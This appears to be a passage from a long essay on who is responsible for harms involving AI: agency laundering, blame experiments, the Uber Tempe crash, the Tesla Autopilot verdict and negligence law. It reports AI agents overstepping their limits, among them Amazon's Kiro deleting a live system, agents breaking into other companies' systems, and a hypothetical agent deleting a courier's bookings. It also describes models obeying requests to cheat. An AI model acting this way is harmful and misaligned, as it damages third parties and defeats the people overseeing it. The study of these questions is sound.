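A sceptic could point out that companies don't have minds either, so Facebook, like its software, might not count as responsible under Johnson's test. Rubel and colleagues reply that people reasonably hold groups to account and attribute reasons to them. If a group's responsibility is only the responsibility of its members, then the members owe the explanation.

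### The choices behind the machine

Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, argues that people are responsible for robots because people design, make, own and run them. (By "slaves" she means servants that someone owns, and she insists that a robot is not a person.) People also set a robot's goals, either directly or by deciding how it will learn. When a tool causes damage, the person operating it is ordinarily at fault, or the manufacturer if the tool was badly made, and Bryson sees no reason to treat robots differently. She adds that a gun is no more a moral agent than a sponge is, even though shooting is more dangerous than cleaning.

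Johnson applies similar reasoning to machines that do things their makers never planned. Suppose a landmine kills a child years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid the mine meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why it was there and why it exploded when she stepped on it.

Johnson then imagines a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them, and learns better methods as it goes. Eventually neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. She thinks this doesn't change their part in the harm, because the program learns the way its designer built it to. She describes releasing something one doesn't fully understand as "risky behavior".

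Blame is easy to assign in these examples because both machines are weapons of a sort. It is harder when a company builds a product to help people and it harms them in a way the company didn't expect. Bryson claims in Freedom to Tinker's *Robots don't threaten, but may be useful threats* that humans have "full authorship" of robots' abilities and goals. This is too strong for a model that learns from billions of examples and whose developer can't fully predict its behaviour. But the developer chose to train it that way and to release it, which is probably enough to support the operator argument.

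The argument depends more on what operators choose to do than on what they gain. Someone who publishes a dangerous model for free is no less to blame than a company that sells one. But the hope of profit helps explain why people take such risks, and it seems fair that those who profit from a risk should also pay for any harm it causes.

### What blaming the computer hides

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, returns to them. Many people contribute to a computer system, so it is hard to tell whose fault a failure is. Developers treat bugs as inevitable. Software companies keep ownership of their products but disclaim liability for them. People also use the computer as a scapegoat, blaming it when something goes wrong.

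Computers now do jobs that people in responsible positions used to do, so it can seem natural for the blame to pass to them too. Nissenbaum also thought that once people find one explanation for an error, they tend to underestimate the part other people played. She compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helps to cause the death but doesn't intend it.

In 2020 the pandemic prevented school-leavers in England from taking their exams, so the exams regulator used an algorithm to adjust the grades their teachers had proposed. It lowered nearly 40 per cent of them. After protests the government went back to the teachers' grades, and the prime minister blamed a "mutant algorithm". IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2021) objected that the algorithm had almost certainly worked as specified, and that people had specified it. The magazine also complained that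 those responsible had kept their jobs, which was only partly true. The education secretary stayed, and blaming the algorithm may have helped the politicians, but the head of the regulator and the most senior civil servant at the education department both left within weeks.

Automation can also remove the person who would have had to answer for a failure. Bryson gives the example of a train that skips its scheduled stop at an unstaffed station at six on a Sunday morning. Nobody is there to apologise or find a taxi for a passenger with a flight to catch. The railway company saves a wage and does not have to deal with the complaint on the spot.

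Rubel and colleagues call one version of this problem "agency laundering". A money launderer mixes illegal cash with the takings of an honest business to hide where it came from. Someone who launders agency obscures their own part in a decision by bringing in another process, person or organisation. On their definition, a person or organisation does this when all of the following are true:

- It is morally responsible for some area of activity.
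- It ensures that something or someone else is partly the cause of what happens there.
- It openly or implicitly credits that other party's actions with morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
- In this way it obscures how far it is itself the cause.
- As a result, it fails to account properly for events for which it is responsible.

The main example is from 2017, when reporters at the news organisation ProPublica discovered that they could aim Facebook adverts at a category of users labelled "Jew hater". Facebook's software had created the category from what people entered in their profiles. It contained only about 2,200 people, too few for an effective campaign, so the software suggested other categories to enlarge the audience. Facebook approved the advert with minor changes.

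Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, responded that the company had never intended or anticipated such a use. Rubel and colleagues don't doubt this, but they consider it inadequate. Facebook had decided to let software create the categories and to sell adverts with very little human review. More review would have cost money. By selling adverts this way, Facebook implied that the categories were suitable. Once discussion turned to the algorithm, the company no longer had to explain why it had set up the system like that.

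Facebook promised to fix the problem, which could be seen as taking responsibility. Rubel and colleagues think the promise shows that the problem had been within Facebook's control. They also think the charge of laundering doesn't depend on whether the company knew about the categories or was merely careless.

A person can delegate a decision without laundering agency. Suppose the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject and gives the decision to a committee she picked because its members agree with her. Rubel and colleagues consider this laundering, because she has hidden her reasons. If she gives the decision to a committee because she believes the department should be run democratically, it is not laundering, even if she can predict the same result. In that case, the members of the department know everything about her decision that they are entitled to know.

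The same test could apply to an organisation that buys software to make its decisions look neutral. The Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023) observes that sellers sometimes promise freedom from human bias, although many systems learn from records of people's biased decisions. A company could also launder its agency through its own staff. UnitedHealth may be doing this when it points to its medical directors, if STAT's report about its goals for patients' stays is right.

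### The political version

Some critics apply the operator argument to the whole AI industry. Ted Chiang, a science fiction writer, said in a 2021 interview that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism, by which he meant fears of how companies will use the technology against people. In an earlier essay, he compared the imagined superintelligent machine, which pursues one goal at any cost, to a company that pursues growth the same way.

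A column in Communications of the ACM, published shortly after the launch of ChatGPT, makes a similar comparison. It refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that aims to collect as many paperclips as possible and turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. The column argues that corporations build AI, and that the fundamental problem is "unregulated profit maximization". It asks computing professionals to stop talking about responsible AI and accept responsibility themselves.

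In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a paper comparing language models to "stochastic parrots", replied that the harms of AI were already happening and came from the actions of the people and corporations deploying it. They said the letter drew attention to imaginary digital minds, and that regulators should instead make companies disclose how they built their systems and answer for the results.

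In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more technical case, arguing that safety depends largely on how people use a model and in what setting, so nobody can assess it by looking at the model alone. For example, the same persuasive email asking someone to click a link can be ordinary marketing or part of a fraud, and the model that writes it has no access to the link's destination. They would therefore put most protections outside the model, for instance in software that scans incoming email.

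These critics agree on much, but they differ on how much AI developers should have to do. Bender and her colleagues want the companies that build AI systems to answer for what those systems produce. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that email providers and other businesses can often prevent misuse better than the developer can.

Robodebt is awkward for Chiang, since the agency responsible had no shareholders, but he spoke only of most fears.

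### Dangerous without being to blame

In July 1989 a fan disc in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart in flight and disabled all of the plane's hydraulic systems. The crew crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, and more than 110 of the 296 people on board died. The disc was made in the early 1970s with a tiny flaw in its titanium, and a crack slowly grew from the flaw. Investigators concluded that inspectors had missed the crack, partly because the airline's inspection process did not allow enough for human limitations.

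The disc was dangerous, even though nobody thought it deserved blame. Engineers examined the metal to find out how the flaw had formed, and regulators ordered checks on other discs. A more conscientious airline might have caught the crack, but the titanium would still have been flawed.

An AI system's properties can be the source of danger even if the system isn't blameworthy. Blame depends on whether the system can answer for its conduct, and a system that can't may still be likely to cause harm.

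Changing one thing and leaving the rest alone helps show where a danger comes from. When OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o, the company and its users were much the same as the week before, but the model had changed. Restoring the previous version removed the new behaviour. A property of the model was therefore a source of the harm, although people at OpenAI had put it there. In Robodebt, by contrast, officials would have raised the same false debts with another program, or with clerks using calculators, if they had kept the same rule about averaging income.

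Johnson calls computers "moral entities", by which she means that their design makes a moral difference even though they aren't moral agents. Brey calls such things "moral factors". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a search engine, which influences what people see by how it orders results.

Narayanan and Kapoor's email example works because a harmless message and a fraudulent one can contain the same words. It applies less well to a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The user's purpose still matters, since a vaccine researcher might ask some of the same questions. But a malicious user would have a much harder time without the model's help, and an email filter would not stop him if he had it.

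### Operators who blame one another

American opponents of gun control often say that guns don't kill people, people do. Nissenbaum and Bryson would agree that a gun can't be guilty. But "people" in the slogan means those who pull the trigger, not the company that decided how fast the gun would fire and whether it had a safety lock. A 2005 US law protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products.

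The slogan has some merit when a murderer would have found another weapon. The usual reply is that a gun's design affects how many people a murderer can kill and how easily a child can fire it by accident. Johnson's account supports this reply because she thinks the designer, the artefact and the user should all be open to moral evaluation.

A developer can agree that people, not AI systems, are to blame for harm and then blame its customers, as gun makers do with the slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people." OpenAI, for example, has argued in its defence against one lawsuit that the user misused ChatGPT.

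Companies can also shift responsibility before anything has gone wrong. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) discusses ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The notice leaves the checking to users, while the chatbot's confident tone encourages them to trust it. The companion app Character.ai reminds users that they are not talking to a real person. Maitra and colleagues ask why teenagers can freely use such apps if they are misleading enough to need warnings.

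Maitra and colleagues don't excuse users altogether. They think courts have rightly penalised lawyers who cited false information from a chatbot, since lawyers have a professional duty to check their sources. Their claim that blaming individuals distracts the public from regulation is less secure, because it relies on studies of the climate change debate and people may argue about AI differently.

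Amazon's response to an outage shows that a company can blame a person and still avoid scrutiny of itself. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was assigned to fix a fault in a service that helps customers track their cloud computing spending. According to Medsker and Virmani, the agent deleted the live system to rebuild it, and customers in mainland China lost the service for 13 hours. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error" because an engineer had broader permissions than they should have had.

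Medsker and Virmani rely on published accounts of the incident. Overly broad permissions are a mistake, so Amazon's explanation may be true, though incomplete. But Amazon had built an agent that could treat deletion as a way to fix a fault, and its rule that two people must approve such changes didn't cover AI agents. The engineer could have made the mistake Amazon described without being the person most to blame.

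Each type of operator can blame another without ever blaming the machine:

| Operator | Whom it might blame | What would weaken its case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A deployer that gave the system too much access, or a user who ignored a warning | Its own tests had revealed the fault before release |
| Deployer | A developer that concealed a fault, or an employee who approved an action | It had left the employee no time or information to judge the action |
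| User | A company that presented the system as reliable | She knew the answer was false, or used the system to hurt someone |

Medsker and Virmani would make developers responsible for limiting what an agent can do and for describing its weaknesses honestly. Deployers would be responsible for granting only the permissions a task needs and for making sure staff can stop the agent in practice. This is a reasonable starting point, although a deployer can't guard against a weakness the developer hasn't found.

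### Harm from operators who mean well

Alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, have one main objection to the political version of this argument, which is that operators can release a harmful system without greed or malice. In Bostrom's thought experiment, nobody needs to be greedy, and the machine doesn't hate anyone but pursues an apparently harmless goal that its designers failed to limit. His warning is therefore compatible with the view that a machine can't deserve blame.

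A public laboratory with no investors or competitors could still train its model on a flawed measure, as OpenAI seems to have done with users' ratings. Conscientious staff would test the model thoroughly by the methods they know, but if it behaves badly only in situations that the tests don't cover, they will release it in good faith.

Critics can answer that releasing the model is still a choice, because staff who can't tell whether it is safe can keep it in the laboratory. This is a fair point about responsibility, and Johnson's remark about risky behaviour supports it. But to choose well, the staff need to know how models fail and which failures their tests would miss, and they can't learn this by examining their own motives.

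Another reply is that the companies at the frontier differ greatly from the public laboratory because they have investors and competitors. Changing their incentives would probably prevent many failures, including some that alignment researchers worry about. But it would prevent only the failures that more time, money or caution could have caught, and nobody knows what share of failures those are.

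Bender and her colleagues would add that talk of powerful future machines distracts people from harms that companies are causing now. They may be right, but the future danger could still be real. It also seems less remote than in 2023, now that OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's systems.

Comparing commercial models with equally capable ones from a developer under no commercial pressure would help test these views. If profit is the main source of danger, the noncommercial models should fail much less often in the same tests. If they failed about as often, the result would favor the alignment researchers' view. As far as is publicly known, no such developer trains models as capable as the leading companies' are, so nobody can make this comparison yet.

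### Two versions of the conclusion

Examining only the operators' motives is a mistake for the same reason that it would have been a mistake to investigate the DC-10 crash without examining the disc. People sometimes move from "the problem isn't AI, it's the companies" to the view that only those motives need attention, which implies that a well-regulated or public-spirited developer would have little to fear from its own systems. Chiang and the column in Communications of the ACM don't quite make this strong version of the operator argument, but readers could easily take it from them.

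The modest version of this argument is that some person or organisation should always have to answer for the harm. People who hold this view can still study what went wrong inside a model and accept that its developer meant well.

A party can also be accountable for harm without being guilty of it. Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain itself to another that can question, judge and perhaps penalise it. The accountable party may not have caused the harm but may be best able to explain what happened or to pay for it.

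Cooper and colleagues conclude that any such arrangement must specify who answers, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. Before giving Kiro access to live systems, Amazon could have agreed to answer to customers for any outage the agent caused. Amazon could still have reported the engineer's mistake, but it would also have had to explain why its approval rule didn't cover the agent.

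## How people assign blame when an AI system is involved

People often blame an AI system for harm, even though most philosophers who write on the subject think an AI system can't deserve blame. Blaming the system helps the companies and users behind it only if people then blame them less. Researchers test whether this happens by giving people versions of the same story about a harm and changing who or what caused it.

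### A hacked bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five such experiments with online participants in Britain and the United States. In most of the stories, a general-purpose AI hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after a conversation with a user called Henry Brown. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the losses, how well it could have foreseen them and how much blame it deserved. The ratings were separate, so a high score for the AI didn't have to lower anyone else's.

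In one experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions of a story about a man named Henry and an AI. In the first, Henry ordered the AI to hack a bank, which is misuse. In the second, he asked it only to "generate money quickly" and let it choose the method. In the third, he asked for nothing, and the AI decided to seek money and power after hearing about his political ambitions. The second and third versions describe misalignment, in which a system pursues something its operators didn't want.

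Another experiment, with 159 people, added the AI's developer to the scenario. In the version where Henry ordered the hack, the developer knew from its own tests that the AI could help attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where the AI chose the method, the developer had failed to test it properly.

| Story | Blame for user | Blame for AI | Blame for developer |
|---|---|---|---|
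| User orders the hack | 87 | 47 | Not in the story |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | Not in the story |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 49 | 73 | Not in the story |
| User orders the hack, developer ignored its test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| AI chooses to hack, developer didn't test properly | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Blame for Henry fell by 37 points when he no longer chose the crime, a very large effect of about 1.4 standard deviations. Also removing his request for money made almost no further difference.

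The stories without a developer gave participants no company to blame, so the AI's high blame scores there don't show that people would excuse a company. When a story included a developer, participants blamed it at least as much as the AI, and usually far more. They blamed a developer that failed to test its model about as much as one that ignored its test results. A developer probably can't avoid blame by not finding out what its model can do, although these two stories differed in other ways too.

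Carro and Lagnado report that adding the developer reduced ratings of the user but not of the AI. Their figures support a weaker claim, that adding the developer may have reduced blame mainly for the user or somewhat for both. In the story where the AI chose to hack, blame for Henry, the user, fell from 50 to 36, and blame for the AI fell from 74 to 68. Henry's drop was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044) and the AI's was not, but a direct test found no significant difference between the two drops. The ratings also came from separate groups of people, recruited for different experiments, and the story with the developer had other new details, such as Henry going shopping while the AI worked.

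Another experiment suggests that the number of parties itself affects blame. It left out the developer and described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Henry's blame fell from 50 to 28, a bigger drop than when the developer was included. If the same happens to deployers, a retailer could escape some blame just because its chatbot depends on several other products. This is a guess, because none of these stories included a deployer.

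Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles. When an AI told Henry to make money and he decided to hack the bank, participants rated his blame at 94, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same decision. People blame machines, but evidently less than they would a person. The main weakness of all five experiments is that they use one unusual crime and tell participants who decided what, which is often the hardest thing to establish after a real incident.

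### Outrage at an algorithm and at its owner

The bank's customers lost money to an obvious crime, but when people judge discrimination, they also care about motive. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) expected people to be less angry when a machine discriminates, because it appears to have no motive. In their main story, a technology company hires almost no women because its screener, either a human resources specialist or an algorithm, gives women's applications lower ratings.

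Among 770 participants, outrage averaged 73 out of 100 at the specialist's actions and 61 at the algorithm's, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The researchers found no significant difference among their first 240 recruits and then added more, which raises the risk of a chance result. But they found the same pattern in five other samples, including one of about 1,500 people chosen to resemble the British population, where the difference was smaller, at 0.26 standard deviations.

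People can be less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm is responsible, yet about as outraged at the company. Bigman and colleagues asked another 458 people how outraged they were at the company before and after they learned of the discrimination. The average rose from 11 to 60 with a human screener and from 24 to 65 with an algorithm. The increase was smaller for the algorithm only because people had disliked its use from the start, and the final scores did not differ significantly. When 211 people instead judged two companies side by side, they judged the one with the algorithm slightly less harshly, at 54 against 60 on a scale of blame, anger and desire to punish.

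Using an algorithm made more difference to answers to a legal question. The researchers asked 225 men whether the company was liable for intentional discrimination, and average agreement was 67 when a human did the screening and 49 when an algorithm did, a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. The participants may have answered correctly, because a company whose software picked up a bias from old records may well not have intended it. That wouldn't necessarily clear the company, since American law also prohibits some discrimination that nobody intended.

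People consider who made an algorithm if they know something about its maker. In a study of 783 people, an algorithm from a software company known for treating women badly caused as much outrage as a biased human, about 5.8 on a seven-point scale. Outrage was 5.0 when the company was known for treating women well.

Other results conflict with the idea that algorithms seem less prejudiced. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 participants, who thought algorithms were more motivated by sexism than humans who did the same thing. It is a conference abstract and doesn't explain the difference, but Bigman worked on both projects, so rivalry between research groups is probably not the reason. More recent results are also mixed. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2025 study in which people held AI more responsible than its human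 partner in everyday tasks, and another 2025 study, on mental health care, in which people judged the two about equally.

A company might hope that people will blame a product more if it has a human personality. Bigman and colleagues described the hiring algorithm to 737 people as a calculating tool or as something with humanlike tastes and opinions. Participants rated the humanlike version as more prejudiced (60 against 46), but outrage was 52 in both groups. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Minjoo Joo in which people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more and blamed the humans involved less. These findings are compatible because Bigman's test of humanlike algorithms didn't ask about the company. A better test would have the same chatbot give the same harmful advice with and without a name and a voice, then ask participants how much compensation the company owes.

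Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, accept that blaming an AI can shield the people behind it, but think investigators can learn from such blame. A complaint that a system is hard to understand points to poor explanations by its makers. A nurse's complaint that she couldn't overrule the software points to the employer who took that power away. Moral condemnation suggests that the system has broken a standard people care about. This is an opinion article, and nobody seems to have tested whether sorting complaints this way leads investigators to the right party. A company could also collect such complaints diligently and still deny fault.

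### Cars with two drivers

A person who shares control with a machine may get more of the blame. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described cars that had killed a pedestrian. Each car had one driver to steer and another to step in, and either could be a human or a machine.

When a human and a machine shared the driving and only one made a mistake, participants blamed the one at fault, about equally whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine on a 100-point scale, in one study of 786 people and another of 382. The machine that steered scored 68 for blame when its backup was another machine, but 57 for the same behaviour when its backup was human. These scores combine ratings of the car and its manufacturer, so a human backup seems to reduce blame for the company too, though the scores don't show by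 how much.

Drivers "are blamed more than their automated cars", according to the paper's title, but the size of the gap varied greatly between studies. It was about 11 points in a later study of 375 people and under 3 points in the largest study, of 2,000 people, which is too small to matter much. Awad and Levine worried that juries would be too lenient on faulty automation and suggested that national rules might have to replace jury decisions. That change looks less urgent if the largest study is the best guide.

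*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) found in an experiment that people mainly blamed the driver of a partly automated car for a crash, even though they recognised that the automation had made the crash harder for the driver to avoid.

Henry Brown received less blame. In the story where he went shopping, his average was only 36, even though the developer expected users to supervise the AI continuously. Perhaps people expect anyone in a driver's seat to watch the road, but don't yet expect someone who gives a chatbot a task to watch it work. If so, blame for users could grow as companies tell them more insistently to supervise their AI agents.

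### Telling a machine to cheat

Someone who gives a task to a machine may feel less responsible for the result, and so ask for things she wouldn't do herself. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested part of this idea in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), which reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants.

In the main task, participants saw the results of die rolls and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the numbers themselves, and about 95 per cent of them were honest. Others had a machine report for them, and gave it instructions in one of three ways:

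- They wrote an explicit rule for what to report for each number on the die. About three-quarters remained honest.
- They chose a set of example reports for the machine to learn from. Fewer remained honest than with explicit rules.
- They set a general goal on a dial that ran from accuracy to profit. Only 12 to 16 per cent asked for full accuracy.

A participant who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has to state the lie explicitly. With the dial, she can get the same money without stating it. That is probably why so many more people cheated, though the main results cover only what participants did and don't measure how responsible they felt. The dial may also have made cheating look like a normal option, since any setting short of full accuracy counted as dishonest. The sums were small and there was no obvious victim, so the exact percentages wouldn't apply to an insurer or a bank.

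Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human or a language model to carry out. People didn't consistently request more cheating from the models than from the humans. But the humans often refused requests for outright cheating, even though they would have gained from it, while the models usually obeyed. Explicitly forbidding the models to cheat reduced the cheating but usually didn't stop it. Newer models may refuse more often, but an employer who replaces staff with software may still lose people who would have objected.

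A manager who tells an AI agent to raise revenue without asking how is in much the same position as the participant with the dial. This is agency laundering, in Rubel and colleagues' sense, only if she also uses the AI to obscure her part in the decision.

### The safety driver in Tempe

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes people who have little control over an automated system but take the blame when it fails. She calls them "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her main examples are the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009.

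On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez, Uber's safety driver, sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed.

Federal investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it switched, it discarded its record of her movement, so it couldn't predict where she was going. Uber's engineers had not designed it to expect pedestrians away from a crossing.

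The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. But Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason, so the warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, to stop the two systems interfering. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, and its system avoided hitting her in 17.

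Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. According to investigators, she looked down for most of the last six seconds and looked up about a second before the impact. Her lawyers said that she had only been listening to the show and was checking a work device. Uber had recently cut the staff in each test car from two people to one. It filmed its drivers but seldom checked the recordings.

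The investigators said the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, and in 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez was the only person charged. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

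Vasquez fits Elish's description only partly, because she had real control over the car. The police concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped in time, and watching the road was her job. But people are bad at watching a machine that almost always works, and Uber relied on one tired or bored person to do it after removing the second operator and turning off Volvo's automatic braking, which might have made up for a lapse. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its test cars and left Volvo's braking on, both of which it could have done before.

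It was therefore fair to blame Vasquez, but unfair that she alone faced prosecution. That may have resulted as much from how criminal law works as from any wish to protect Uber. A prosecutor can point to the moment when a driver looked at her phone, but it is much harder to prove a crime when engineers, managers and executives each made a decision that looked defensible at the time.

### From short stories to juries and voters

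In surveys, Americans favour holding AI companies responsible. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for stricter rules, reported in 2023 that about three-quarters of voters thought AI companies should be liable for harm from the technology they create. Voters were giving their view of companies in general and didn't have to choose between a developer, a business that had adapted its model and a careless user, so the result is a poor guide to how they would assign blame in a case like the furniture retailer's.

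In a survey reported in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), Gabriel Lima and colleagues found that people wanted to punish automated agents even though they didn't think this would deter future harm or give wrongdoers what they deserved. Blaming a machine may therefore be partly an expression of anger, and someone who assigns an AI most of the blame might still want the developer to pay all the compensation.

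Jurors work under very different conditions from the participants in these experiments, who read a few paragraphs of undisputed facts and answer alone, with no consequences for anyone. Jurors hear two sides dispute the facts, get instructions on the law from a judge and have to reach a decision together. In some cases they must also divide the damages into shares that add up to 100 per cent, which separate ratings never require. A victim's lawyer will also make sure the jury hears about the developer, especially if the developer has more money than the user. A trial therefore probably resembles the stories in which the developer got most of the blame.

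Voters are harder to predict. Many will have read only a headline, which may mention a chatbot but leave out the company that released it, much like the stories with no developer. Even those who firmly believe companies should pay may vote based on taxes or immigration instead.

Mock juries would be a better guide than individual ratings. Researchers could give several groups the same evidence about the Tempe crash, but tell only half of them that Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Each group would then agree on how much Uber and Vasquez should pay. If Vasquez's share was nearly the same whether or not groups knew about the braking system, Elish's worry would apply to juries as well as to prosecutors.

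## How the law divides liability among developers, deployers and users

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami divided the blame for a fatal crash between the driver and Tesla, which had made his car. In April 2019 the driver, George McGee, was in Key Largo, Florida, driving a Model S with Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Carrier Management (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside it. She died and he was seriously injured.

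The jurors found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. The award in *Benavides v. Tesla* came to exactly $242,570,000, and one can retrace how they reached it:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value of everything the victims lost | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33 per cent | $42.57 million |
| McGee's 67 per cent, which Tesla doesn't pay | $86.43 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla alone | $200 million |
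| Tesla's total | $242.57 million |

Of Tesla's $42.57 million in compensatory damages, about $19.5 million goes to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. In Florida a defendant generally pays only its own percentage of these damages, based on its share of the fault. The percentages did not affect the punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant and made up more than four-fifths of the award.

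Tesla's share of the blame might still affect the punitive damages it owes. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla claims a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. If that means three times Tesla's own $42.57 million share, its total falls to about $170 million, and each percentage point of blame changes that total by more than $5 million. The limit would not reduce the award if it means three times the full $129 million in compensatory damages.

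Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla, which had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, has appealed. It argues that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 9 November 2026).

After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged only the driver. In the Miami case, the jury assigned the driver twice as much blame as the company but still made the company pay nearly a quarter of a billion dollars. Before a jury can divide blame this way, the victim needs a legal ground for making a particular party pay. For harm involving AI, there are four main grounds.

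### How much care is enough

Suppose the furniture retailer now uses an AI agent to book deliveries. An employee tells it to get ten sofas to customers by Friday. A courier that the retailer has never used has no free slots, so the agent exploits a weakness in the courier's booking system and deletes other people's bookings. The courier loses $400,000. Something similar may already have happened on a small scale. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* mentions an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else.

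The courier's most obvious claim is negligence. It must show that someone failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm, and that this caused its loss. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test of how much care is reasonable, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while the man in charge of it was away. One ought to take a precaution if

C < P × L

where C is what the precaution costs, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss. Most precautions only make an accident less likely, so in practice P is the amount by which the probability falls.

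Suppose the retailer's agent has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing a $400,000 loss like the courier's. The retailer could require an employee to approve anything the agent does on another company's system, which would cost $10,000 a year in staff time and cut the chance to 1 per cent. This would reduce the expected annual loss by 4 per cent of $400,000, or $16,000, so a retailer that skips it is negligent. The retailer could also pay someone $60,000 a year to watch the agent constantly and remove the remaining 1 per cent chance. But that would reduce the expected loss by only $4,000 a year, so a retailer that doesn't do it has still been careful enough.

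The calculation is different for the developer because it has many customers. If 20,000 businesses use the agent and each still has the 1 per cent risk, the expected losses come to $80 million a year. Extra testing and retraining that cost $5 million and halved the risk would cut those losses by $40 million, so the developer ought to do it. Negligence law is meant to make the developer count all of these losses, even though a developer interested only in money would count just its own share.

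No court will have figures like these. According to Lawfare, a website about law and security, courts look at earlier cases, expert opinion and industry standards. If the defendant broke a safety law meant to prevent that kind of harm, courts often treat this as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Standards for AI agents are still emerging, so the courier's lawyers would look for documents instead. An internal test in which the model broke into another company's system would badly hurt the developer's defense. The retailer's defense would suffer if it had switched off an approval step to save time.

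An injured person may not need to know what happened inside the model to show fault. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone.

The hardest question is often whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) argues that the answer depends on how generally one describes the harm. For example, few people would have predicted that a delivery agent would delete a courier's bookings. But researchers have warned for years that AI systems may pursue a goal in ways nobody intended, and the developer sold the system anyway. She thinks courts should use the general description, because otherwise companies could escape liability altogether by citing the unpredictability of AI.

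Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, is less confident. He told the *New York Times*, in an article carried by The Indian Express, that negligence could be difficult to prove when a model behaves harmfully in a way it never has before. Both may be right, since Lior mainly describes what courts should do, while Calo describes what they might do. If a description of the risk as general as "the AI may do something harmful" is enough, nearly everything is foreseeable, and the foreseeability requirement no longer protects anyone who was careful about the dangers they knew of. In any case, break-ins by agents are much easier to foresee now than they were before July 2026.

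The courier's claim could also fail for a reason unrelated to AI, since American courts often refuse damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial, with no injury or property damage. Not all of them have settled whether deleted records count as property.

### A defective model or a disobedient employee

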